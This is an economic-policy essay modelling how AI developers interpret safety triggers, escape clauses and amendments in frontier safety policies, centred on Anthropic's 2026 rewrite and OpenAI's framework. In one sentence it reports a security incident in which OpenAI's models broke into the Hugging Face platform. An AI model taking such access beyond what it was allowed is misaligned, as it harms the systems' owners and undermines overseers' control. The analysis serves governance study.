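When Anthropic declared its research threshold met, the declaration obliged it to do very little. If its policy had still called for a long pause, it would have had a strong reason to interpret the same evidence differently. A promise loses value when the developer interprets the trigger, and the size of the loss depends on how far the developer's wishes differ from society's and how great a burden a declaration would place on the developer. A small model can quantify both factors.

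### One hidden number

Suppose each new AI model has a danger level θ (theta), equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that only the developer sees. Society wants the strength of the safeguards to match the danger, so a model with a danger level of 0.7 should get safeguards of strength 0.7. The developer pays for the safeguards, but other people would suffer most of the harm, so it prefers safeguards that are weaker by a fixed amount b, its bias. If b is 0.2, it would give this model safeguards of strength 0.5. Everyone knows b. Safeguards of strength 0 still provide some protection, the amount that suits the least dangerous model, so a developer may want to go below 0.

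Society's loss is the square of the gap between the safeguards and the danger, so a gap of 0.4 is four times as bad as a gap of 0.2. Safeguards that are too strong also count as a loss, because they waste money and delay useful products. Nobody has measured b for an AI company, so the values below are only illustrations.

A regulator could ignore the developer and require a level of 0.5 for every model. The developer then has nothing to misreport, but the safeguards are much too weak for the most dangerous models and much too strong for the safest. The average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

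The regulator could instead ask the developer how dangerous the model is and set the safeguards according to the answer. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this kind of unverified report in 1982. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer whose model had a danger of 0.7 would report 0.5. The regulator would learn to add 0.2, the developer would start subtracting more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Only rough claims can stay credible. When b is 0.2, the developer can say no more than whether the danger is above or below 0.9, and the regulator sets safeguards at the middle of the reported range, 0.95 or 0.45. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.9 wants safeguards of 0.7, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two reports. It would prefer the high report if its model were more dangerous and the low report if it were less dangerous, which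 makes both reports credible. But nine models in ten get the same report, so the regulator learns little, and the loss falls only to 0.061.

If the regulator lets the developer choose freely, the safeguards are always 0.2 too weak, and the loss is 0.2 squared, or 0.040. This is better than acting on the developer's reports, even though the developer is equally biased in both cases, because the safeguards now rise and fall with the actual danger.

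This works only if the regulator does not override the developer's choice. If it sees the developer choose 0.5, it can infer that the danger is 0.7, and it will be tempted to demand 0.7. A developer that expects this will choose something else, and the regulator will again have to interpret unreliable signals. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, study how the best arrangement changes with the regulator's ability to keep a promise not to override.

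The regulator can do better still by setting a floor and letting the developer choose any level above it. Bengt Holmström posed this as a delegation problem in 1977. An informed but biased party makes the decision, and the other party can't pay it to decide well but can limit which decisions it may take. In an example with squared losses, Holmström found that the best limit is a single range of permitted decisions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) work out the best set more generally in *Optimal delegation* and find that a single range is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

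In this model the best floor equals b. A floor of 0.2 affects only models with danger below 0.4, since the developer would choose more than 0.2 for the others anyway. The average danger of the affected models is 0.2, so the floor is right for them on average. It is too strict for those with danger below 0.2 and too lenient for those between 0.2 and 0.4, but the gap is never larger than 0.2, which is what the developer's own choice would leave. The loss falls to 0.029.

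| Arrangement | Average loss if b = 0.2 | Average loss if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Regulator acts on the developer's report | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Developer has full discretion | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Developer has discretion above a floor of b | 0.029 | 0.075 |

Discretion above a floor removes about 65 percent of the loss from a fixed level when the bias is 0.2, but only about 10 percent when the bias is 0.4. At a bias of 0.4, full discretion causes nearly twice the loss of a fixed level.

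The developer's reports stop carrying any information once its bias, b, reaches 1/4. Suppose its model is as dangerous as possible, with θ = 1. A regulator that believed a report of extreme danger would require safeguards of about 1, and one that had learned nothing would require 0.5. A developer with a bias of 0.25 wants 0.75, halfway between the two. If its bias is any larger, it would rather have the regulator think its model is average, even in this extreme case. Every developer then makes the same reassuring report whatever it has found, and the regulator is right to ignore it. This can happen even if the developer is not especially ill-intentioned, because a bias of 1/4 only means that it wants safeguards a quarter of the scale below what society wants.

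Discretion remains useful at somewhat larger values of b. Full discretion becomes worse than a fixed level when b passes about 0.29, because b squared then exceeds 1/12. Discretion above a floor is better than a fixed level until b reaches 1/2. At that point the best floor is 0.5, and the developer would choose no more than that even for the most dangerous model, so the floor is in effect a fixed level.

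These cut-offs assume that every danger level is equally likely, but the case for a floor is more general. Alonso and Matouschek (2007) show that this kind of limit is best for any smooth distribution if the bias is small. Their agent wants too much, so their limit is a ceiling rather than a floor.

### Floors and trust in practice

Anthropic's 2026 policy looks much like discretion above a floor. The company promises to keep its existing protections against weapons misuse, or better ones, and mostly decides for itself what else its models need. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) describe the promises that Anthropic makes regardless of its competitors as "relatively modest". The model suggests that this form is sensible. To check whether a developer is respecting a floor, an outsider has to examine the safeguards, which is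 already hard, but doesn't have to establish how dangerous the AI system is.

However, a floor has to rise as models become more dangerous. Suppose the next generation's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and b is still 0.2. The best floor is then 0.7. A floor left at 0.2 would have no effect, because the developer would already want at least 0.3 even for its safest model, and the loss would return to 0.040. A company could therefore keep its promise never to weaken its safeguards and still end up with full discretion.

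The value of discretion also depends heavily on which company has it. Doubling the bias b from 0.2 to 0.4 quadruples the loss from full discretion. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asking who decides whether a developer's "strong argument" for safety really is strong. Even readers who trust Anthropic to judge its own argument may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. Karnofsky hopes other companies will adopt policies like Anthropic's. If they do, the same text could work tolerably well at a company with a small bias and be worse than a crude fixed rule at a company with a large one, and outsiders can't observe b directly either.

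### A trigger that the developer interprets

An if-then commitment usually gives the developer fewer options than the model has so far. Suppose a policy requires safeguards of 0.25 for AI models with a danger below 0.5, and 0.75 for those above it. Outsiders can see the safeguards but not the danger. If the developer applied the trigger honestly, the average loss would be 0.021, lower than any loss in the table.

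But a developer with a bias of 0.2 prefers the stronger safeguards only if the danger is above 0.7. It will find reasons to treat models between 0.5 and 0.7 as below the trigger, so 40 percent of the models that cross the trigger go undeclared. The loss is 0.041, about the same as if the developer chose freely with no policy. With a bias of 0.4, it declares only models above 0.9, and 80 percent go undeclared. The loss is 0.101, which is worse than requiring 0.5 for every model.

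In this example, a developer with a bias of 0.2 still installs stronger safeguards for its most dangerous models, but the promise delivers almost none of the improvement that the trigger was supposed to bring. Someone who read only its text would greatly overestimate how much protection it provides.

The developer also faces no penalty here for misreading the trigger. In practice, other people sometimes find out, and customers, employees or courts may then penalize the developer.

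### When a developer will declare

A developer that knows its model has crossed a trigger can compare two costs. Declaring costs it K, which covers the safeguards, delay or pause that the policy requires. If it stays silent, there is a chance q that someone shows it misread the trigger, and it then suffers a loss L. A developer that cares only about these costs will declare if

K ≤ q × L

Suppose L is 18, in any unit of money. If the consequence costs 10, the developer declares the trigger crossed only if the chance of exposure is at least 10/18, or about 0.56. If the consequence costs 3, a chance of about 0.17 is enough. When the chance is 0.3, the expected penalty is 5.4, so the developer will admit to crossing the trigger if the consequence costs 3 but not if it costs 10.

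A harsher consequence can therefore lead to fewer declarations, but it may still be worth having. Suppose the chance of exposure varies from case to case and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer then declares about 44 percent of crossed triggers when the consequence costs 10, and about 83 percent when it costs 3. The harsher consequence does more good overall if, each time the developer applies it, it prevents more than about 1.9 times as much harm as the milder one. A pause that averted a catastrophe would easily meet this threshold, but a burdensome security rule that barely helped would not.

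The chance of exposure depends on the kind of danger. A developer that denied its model could break into hardened networks would run a large risk of exposure, because a body like the AI Security Institute can have the model try. The risk would be much smaller for a developer that denied its model could help novices make biological weapons, since even a trial with 153 people in a real laboratory could not settle the question for the models of 2025. If the chance of exposure is only 0.1 and L is still 18, the developer won't declare a danger when it would lose more than 1.8 by doing so. The same harsh consequence may therefore work for hacking but lead the developer to deny the danger in biology.

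All of this assumes that the developer knows whether its model has crossed the trigger. Often it doesn't, and that uncertainty makes silence easier. If the developer thinks the odds are even, the expected penalty for silence is half as large. It will then declare a crossing whose consequence costs 3 only if the chance of exposure is at least 0.33. If the consequence costs 10, the chance would have to be above 1, so no amount of scrutiny would make the developer declare. The developer can also stay silent without anyone lying. When the evidence is ambiguous, a team that would suffer from one reading may sincerely believe the other.

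If a policy requires precautions unless the developer has ruled the danger out, a developer that breaks its commitment is more likely to be exposed, even without any new test. A critic then only has to show that the evidence was inconclusive.

### Pressure inside Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, worked mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, and led the February 2026 rewrite. In a personal post on that rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says that Anthropic's risk assessment had come under "distortive pressures".

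The pressure came from the policy's higher thresholds, which covered more advanced weapons and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. The old policy gave few details of the safeguards these would require, but Karnofsky says people generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights that well in time without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or putting so much effort into security that progress would slow about as much. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) describes the old policy as having a "binary trigger", so a single determination that a model had crossed a threshold would have led to the whole pause or slowdown.

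Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky thought it would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and there was similar pressure to conclude that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026) quotes Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, who wrote that very crisp thresholds with very concrete consequences had "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics".

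Karnofsky describes the lower threshold for weapons quite differently. Anthropic had to make its models hard to trick into giving dangerous help, which turned out to be ambitious but achievable. Researchers prioritized building better filters largely because the policy required them, and several departments had to cooperate to deploy the filters. Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached the same level of protection without this policy or one very like it.

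This contrast fits the inequality, but it also shows that K isn't fixed. A developer facing a burdensome consequence can make it less burdensome by preparing early, as the policies' designers hoped, or avoid it by reading the trigger narrowly. Anthropic could prepare for the filters, but it could do little to make protection against state-backed attackers practical within two years, so it was under pressure to read the trigger narrowly instead. A harsh consequence is thus most likely to distort a developer's judgment when the developer can't realistically prepare for it.

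Karnofsky writes that he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. When a critic took his remarks as evidence that the company could not govern itself, he replied in the comments that he had meant psychological pressures, not pressure from executives. He added that people regularly feel pressure not to admit they were wrong, and that this doesn't mean their institution has failed.

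Karnofsky's testimony is good evidence that the pressure existed, since it is an awkward thing for an employee to say about their company. It is weaker evidence about whether the pressure had any effect, because he was arguing for a more flexible policy and people who make a judgment under pressure can't easily tell whether it was biased. METR's review of the February 2026 report leaves that question open. In that report, Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no", a small choice that bias could have influenced, although it could equally have been a careless mistake.

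The simple inequality also leaves out employees who care about safety for its own sake. Karnofsky thinks these policies work mostly through such employees. In the model, they would reduce the company's bias and raise the chance of exposure. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post, who seemed to have inside knowledge but claimed no authority to speak for Anthropic, thought that "easily a dozen people" would resign and blow the whistle if the company hid evidence of much greater risk to avoid regulation. The prospect of this probably deters outright concealment, but it does less to prevent an optimistic reading of ambiguous evidence, because a potential whistleblower would have nothing definite to reveal.

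Developers have also sometimes taken a precaution without declaring that its trigger had occurred, as Anthropic did with its biology protections in 2025 and its sabotage report in February 2026. The inequality treats declaring and acting as a single decision, so it cannot explain these cases. A company may be willing to pay for safeguards but not to declare the trigger met, because a declaration may have its own drawbacks, such as setting a precedent or alarming customers.

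### After the consequence became milder

The 2026 rewrite made it much less burdensome for Anthropic to declare the research threshold met. Karnofsky expected this to improve the company's honesty. Under the old policy, he writes, Anthropic would constantly have had to argue either that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards met the requirements. A Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk, "whatever it is".

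Some evidence suggests that he was right. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk and disclosed a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months. In November, it declared that it had met the research threshold. The inequality predicts more declarations when K falls, but the other two terms had probably risen. METR had spent eleven weeks examining the company's research and had publicly questioned its earlier reading of the threshold, which made exposure more likely. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, so it risked liability to investors if it hid an important fact. AI progress at the company was speeding up too, so an unbiased developer might have made the same declaration at the same time, and a single case is not enough to separate these explanations.

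A milder consequence did not make every statement more candid. The public version of the August report put the acceleration from AI below a factor of two and left out the doubts in the private version. At the time, Anthropic's policy would have required little of the company even if the figure had been two. A company may want to avoid alarming people even when its own policy gives it no reason to.

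### An independent reader instead

Critics thought Anthropic had drawn the wrong lesson from the pressure. Replying to Karnofsky, the commenter aysja argued that if the prospect of a pause tempted the company to misrepresent risk, this cast serious doubt on its ability to govern itself. Anthropic's solution was to remove that consequence. Aysja wrote that the company would still face a conflict between commercial success and safety, and would now be free to deploy very unsafe models.

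*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a critique of that year's version, had already suggested strong third-party auditing. It objected that the process for deciding whether a model needed stronger safeguards amounted to little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Williams and Freund, who support the 2026 rewrite on balance, accept that the consequences in the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare its thresholds. But they note that the company is still "grading its own homework" under the new policy, because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

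Karnofsky answers that outside review is risky and new. A reviewer sees highly sensitive information and has great credibility with the public. If it judges the company unfairly, the company can't easily defend itself without revealing that information. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Anthropic therefore wanted to gain experience before committing to regular reviews.

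These were reasonable concerns in February 2026. By November they were weaker, because METR had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report and publicly disagreed with the company without causing obvious serious harm. The worry about donations remains, and it should make outsiders slightly more suspicious of a favorable review than of a critical one.

An outside reader who can only publish a finding still raises q, the chance of exposure. If L is 18 and the consequence costs 10, raising q from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the developer willing to declare without weakening the consequence. Cutting the consequence's cost to 3 also makes the developer willing to declare, but declaring then triggers a much weaker response. If the only problem with the old policy was the temptation to misread it, an independent reader was clearly the better remedy.

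Karnofsky, however, thought the consequence itself, a pause, was wrong. He thought a company that paused alone on ambiguous evidence would probably look alarmist and encourage its competitors. If so, an honest outside judge of the trigger would have made matters worse by forcing Anthropic into a pause that helped nobody. Someone who thinks such a pause would have been valuable should want to keep it and have an outsider judge whether the trigger has been met. The testimony about distorted judgment doesn't settle this disagreement, because it would be equally true whichever side was right. Anthropic needed the separate argument against pausing alone to justify removing the consequence.

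Access is not enough for an outside reader if the consequence is very expensive. When K is greater than L, the developer will stay silent even if exposure is certain. A pause of several years might well hurt a leading developer more than any embarrassment over a misread threshold. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post doubted that Anthropic would hold back a model just because METR or the British institute told it to, and pointed out that third-party testing still leaves the decision with the company. For consequences of that size, the outside reader would have to decide whether the trigger had been met, without the developer being able to overrule it.

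## Escape clauses and the power to rewrite the policy

A developer can get out of its promise in three ways. It can read the trigger narrowly and conclude that nothing is due, invoke an escape clause (a provision that releases it in stated circumstances), or amend the policy to remove the promise. The last two would remain available even if an outsider had the last word on whether a trigger had occurred. A narrow reading is hard to spot, because a developer that reports no danger looks the same whether or not it bent the definition. Invoking an escape clause usually requires an announcement. An amendment is also public, but the developer can describe it as an improvement, sometimes correctly.

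A developer that wants to get out of a commitment will tend to choose the way out that loses it the least. Suppose, as before, that it loses 18 if someone shows that it misread its trigger, and that the chance of this is 0.3. Its expected loss from a narrow reading is then 5.4. If it would lose 10 by invoking the escape clause and 7 by amending the policy, it will read the trigger narrowly whenever it would lose more than 5.4 by keeping the promise. An independent reader might raise the chance of exposure to 0.9, and the expected loss to 16.2, but the developer would then amend the policy instead. Making the escape clause stricter would change nothing in either case, because the developer would not be using it.

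### Why leaving should cost something

Economists nevertheless have a good argument for including an escape clause. Susanne Lohmann made it about central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). A government wants people to expect low inflation, but once they do, it is tempted to let prices rise a little to boost employment. It can guard against this by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. But such a banker may do too little in a severe recession.

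Lohmann's solution lets the government overrule the central banker, but with a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times the penalty would outweigh the benefit of overruling, so the banker can ignore the government. In a crisis the benefit would be greater, so the banker gives way just far enough to avoid being overruled. People get a firm commitment most of the time and flexibility in an emergency.

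A safety promise could work similarly. Suppose a developer normally loses 3 units by keeping it, but would lose 30 if a reckless rival were about to take the lead. If the developer would lose nothing by leaving, it leaves at once. If it would lose 10, it stays in normal times and leaves in the emergency. If it would lose 50, it never leaves, even when staying would make everyone less safe.

If leaving a commitment carries a fixed penalty of 10, a developer gains by leaving for a product launch worth 30, even when there is no emergency. A fixed penalty won't separate the two cases, because commercial temptations can be as large as any crisis. The penalty has to be larger when the developer invents the emergency than when the emergency is real.

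The wording METR suggested in 2023 came fairly close to this. A developer could continue scaling its models if it believed that the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It then had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. The developer had to state clearly that the catastrophic risks were immediate and that its own systems were among the causes. It also had to keep working with governments on limits that would apply to every developer.

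The required admission discouraged companies from misusing this exit. A company that merely wanted to launch a product would have to tell officials that the product was part of an immediate catastrophic risk, and the officials could act on that. In a real emergency, officials might already agree, and the statement would help bring about the limits the company was supposed to be seeking. A public admission would have been a stronger deterrent, but METR did not require one.

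The wording works less well when the developer is unsure. Karnofsky, who helped METR frame the proposal, wrote in 2026 that it had overestimated how clearly tests would reveal danger, and that he would now tone down the language about immediate risk. Anthropic could not say in February 2026 whether the biological risk from its models was high, so it could not honestly have declared that its scaling was unsafe. An honest developer in that position therefore cannot use METR's exit, which makes it more tempting to read the trigger narrowly.

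### Clauses about rivals

Developers adopted the idea of an escape clause but mostly made it cheaper to use.

| Text | When the developer may relax its safeguards | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Other developers' scaling poses unacceptable risk, and nothing else has worked | Admit that its own scaling is unsafe; seek limits on everyone |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments; publish its case as far as possible |
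| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival has passed, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own; press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has developed or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this; judge that relaxing adds little risk; announce it; stay more protective than the rival |

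Williams and Freund compare Anthropic's two clauses, and the second covers far more situations. The 2023 clause applied only if the other party was a reckless bad actor and AI would be useful in stopping it. Under the 2024 clause, an ordinary competitor with weaker filters might have been enough. Anthropic put the 2024 version in a footnote, which may be why many readers never noticed that the promise had become conditional on what other companies did. Karnofsky had suggested an even looser clause in his 2024 paper for Carnegie, which would let a developer stop complying if a rival outside the system was close to building more capable models.

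OpenAI's clause attracted more attention. Fortune (2025) reports that critics focused on a single line, in which the company said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI listed the conditions in the next sentence, and one is stricter than Anthropic's because the rival must already have acted. But the required announcement is much milder than METR's. OpenAI would announce an adjustment that it has judged not to meaningfully increase the overall risk, rather than admit that it is doing something unsafe. A company could easily say that whether or not it was true. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival, which ties its minimum level of protection to whatever the rival does.

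OpenAI may be able to relax its safeguards without invoking the escape clause. Under its April 2025 framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could therefore lower the standard for sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI would not have to announce the change.

Google DeepMind and Meta accounted for competitors in their commitments in other ways. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In its framework of the same month, Meta made the comparison with competitors part of the trigger. A model reached the highest risk level, at which Meta would stop development, only if it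 would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Once a competitor had released a model that could do the same, Meta's model would not meet the trigger, so Meta would not need an escape clause.

All these conditions add a second trigger that outsiders cannot verify, and the developer may not be able to observe it either. The developer knows its own models better than anyone else does, but it has to guess at its rivals' unreleased models, filters and security.

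In a February 2026 appendix to its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses its research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, and it must match them. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies".

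Neither promise covers the most worrying case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The second promise also lapses easily, because the evidence has to cover every relevant rival. With four rivals, each with an independent 70 percent chance of supplying strong evidence, all four would do so only about 24 percent of the time.

As Williams and Freund point out, the rewrite also changed the default. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals lacked equivalent ones. Under the appendix, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind. When nobody can tell what rivals are doing, the old text kept the strong safeguards in place, while the new text does not require them. Information about rivals is usually poor, so the change of default probably matters more than the wording of either condition.

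The appendix began to matter in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold, based on models it expected to build. Whether it owed a delay then depended largely on whether a competitor was close behind. The July text, version 3.4, keeps both promises and also contains a sentence from April in which Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic could consider a pause and reject it without breaking its word.

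### Who can change the text

Companies have always said they would revise these policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of published frameworks, notes that developers may update them as they learn more about the risks. METR's 2023 proposal had said that such changes should not happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's governing trust. Anthropic must publish the new text and record the differences, but it can do so on the day the text takes effect, as it did with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and company leaders decide, although the board can reverse their decisions. Neither company has to give advance notice or get an outsider's consent.

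Amendments can tighten or loosen a policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it dropped the requirement to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to all its regular-clearance staff. It is more dangerous for a developer to change a promise just before it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did with its security standard in May 2025, than to make many changes.

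OpenAI came close to this position in August 2026. Its framework required it to "halt further development" of a model with a Critical capability until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI had not yet specified them in April 2025, but expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI would therefore write the standard that determined when a halt could end. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

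On 18 August, with early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also cites a security incident in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Two weeks later, when OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold, it still linked to the April 2025 framework and set out the required safeguards in the announcement. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it now thought training runs should require, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

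The model therefore arrived before the update. OpenAI had said only that it expected to update in time, so this was not clearly a broken promise. OpenAI also changed its practices as well as its policy. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring needed about 20 percent more computing power for the work it covered. But nobody reading the framework in July could have worked out which safeguards would end a halt, or checked later whether OpenAI had ended it too soon.

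### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the largest use so far of the power to amend. It kept the company's current protections but removed most of its promises about future ones.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of catastrophically dangerous models unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | A duty to delay only in the two situations that depend on rivals |
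| Present protections against weapons misuse | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better, whatever rivals do |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Rising safety levels, including security against state-backed thieves | Mostly recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone |
| Goals | Set by the safety levels | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is not a hard commitment |
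| Reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers internal models that pose significant extra risk |
| Oversight | A Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel for staff complaints | The same, with outside review of some heavily redacted reports |

Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but it did not commit to delaying a model in the meantime. Under the old policy, it had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job. The rewrite removed that requirement and redefined the research threshold.

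A developer that deletes a trigger from its policy no longer has to decide whether its models have met it. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from its policy, along with a reference to hacking as a capability under assessment, and did not explain why. They suggest that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Just over six months later, OpenAI put a model in its highest risk category for hacking.

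Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem: each company would be safer if all were careful, but none would gain much by being careful alone. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company had also found its thresholds too ambiguous to persuade others to act, and Karnofsky thought the threat of a pause was distorting its risk assessments.

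Karnofsky also thinks that pausing unilaterally could be right in some circumstances, and he has written a private document about what they might be. But they depend on things like the political climate and whether others would find the evidence convincing, and he has very little confidence that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule. He would therefore leave the decision open, which in practice leaves it to Anthropic. His argument resembles one from the economic theory of incomplete contracts.

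Part of the old escape clause remains. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk industry-wide, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its trust must both approve the report if this reasoning plays a major role. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms". These requirements preserve much of the damaging admission that METR described. But the developer in METR's account made the admission to escape a duty to stop, and Anthropic no longer has a general duty to stop. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the risk is high enough to require the admission.

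### Was the old policy a commitment?

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that a promise to pause is not a commitment if whoever made it can change it at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always regarded the policy as a first version, and that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically.

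The documents support the critics' claim that Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment to a concrete framework" in 2023, and in its 2024 notes it reaffirmed a commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Others understood the policy the same way. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a hopeful future in which companies commit to stop scaling at set capability levels and resume only when they meet safety targets. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the pledge meant that if Anthropic could not make its models safe, "they would stop building them". Habryka recalls that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, though he says Karnofsky never did.

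Anthropic conceded the point in version 3.0, writing that its previous policy had committed it to keeping risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This makes the old promise sound firmer than it was, because the 2024 footnote did take other developers into account. Outsiders can hardly be blamed for missing the footnote when Anthropic's own description left it out. Karnofsky says he wishes the original policy had seemed less like a unilateral commitment.

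The documents also support Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, though they gave readers little warning that it might remove the if-then promise. The 2023 policy says in its opening paragraph that the framework "will evolve over time", but does not say how far. One commenter on Karnofsky's post, aysja, thought readers could reasonably have expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove that promise. The escape clause favors aysja's reading. If Anthropic had expected readers to think it could drop its restrictions whenever competition made them inconvenient, it would have had little reason to describe the extreme emergency in which it might loosen them.

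Habryka's argument that the power to revise means there was never a commitment goes too far. Lohmann's government can overrule its central banker and is still committed to the extent that it loses something by doing so. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through, which he offers as evidence that Anthropic could not revise the policy at will. During that year the old policy still had effects, including the better filters that he credits to it. But most of the obstacles to revision were inside the company, and outsiders had no way to measure them or keep them in place. The old policy was therefore a commitment of uncertain strength, and Anthropic had more control over that strength than anyone who relied on the policy.

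Karnofsky reasonably argues that rigid promises can bind a company to bad actions. A pause that only handed the lead to a careless rival could well do harm. But this supports having an escape clause that is burdensome to invoke, which Anthropic already had, and does not necessarily support removing the promise. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed to invoke its escape clause. He decided against it, but said that keeping it would not obviously have been wrong.

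Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the clause, or drop it and explain why. They would not have relied on the clause, because invoking it would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Version 3.0 doesn't remove this problem, since Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its own contribution to the risk is small. The new policy does at least require the company to publish that argument and get its board and trust to approve it.

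Williams and Freund conclude that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain promises it will not follow in practice, though they still count lost trust as a harm. Mowshowitz, who was much angrier about the change, agreed that announcing it in advance was better than breaking the promise later. Both are right about that comparison. Anthropic also made the change before it had declared the relevant threshold met, so critics could debate it without a particular model's release at stake.

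Their conclusion assumes that Anthropic would not have kept its promise, which is the part the documents support least. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and Karnofsky did not believe that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Later events have made that less certain. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August 2026, while its framework still required it to halt at the Critical level, and Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November. Neither pause shows that a company would stop for years, which Karnofsky feared the old policy would require.

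Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared its research threshold met. Under the old text, it would probably have had to secure its models against state-backed thieves, pause, invoke the footnote or find a reason to doubt the evidence. Because of the rewrite, Anthropic didn't have to choose, so nobody will learn which option it would have taken.

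## Reputation as the enforcer

The examples so far assume that a developer loses 18 if someone shows that it misread its trigger. No court imposes this loss for breaking a voluntary policy, so it has to come from people who stop trusting the company. Economists call agreements enforced this way relational contracts, and have mostly studied them inside ordinary firms. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment. In a typical year, half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on management's view of qualities like cooperation and dependability. A worker could hardly prove their dependability in court. The company could save money one year by claiming that nobody had been dependable, but its workers would then have little reason to be dependable the next year.

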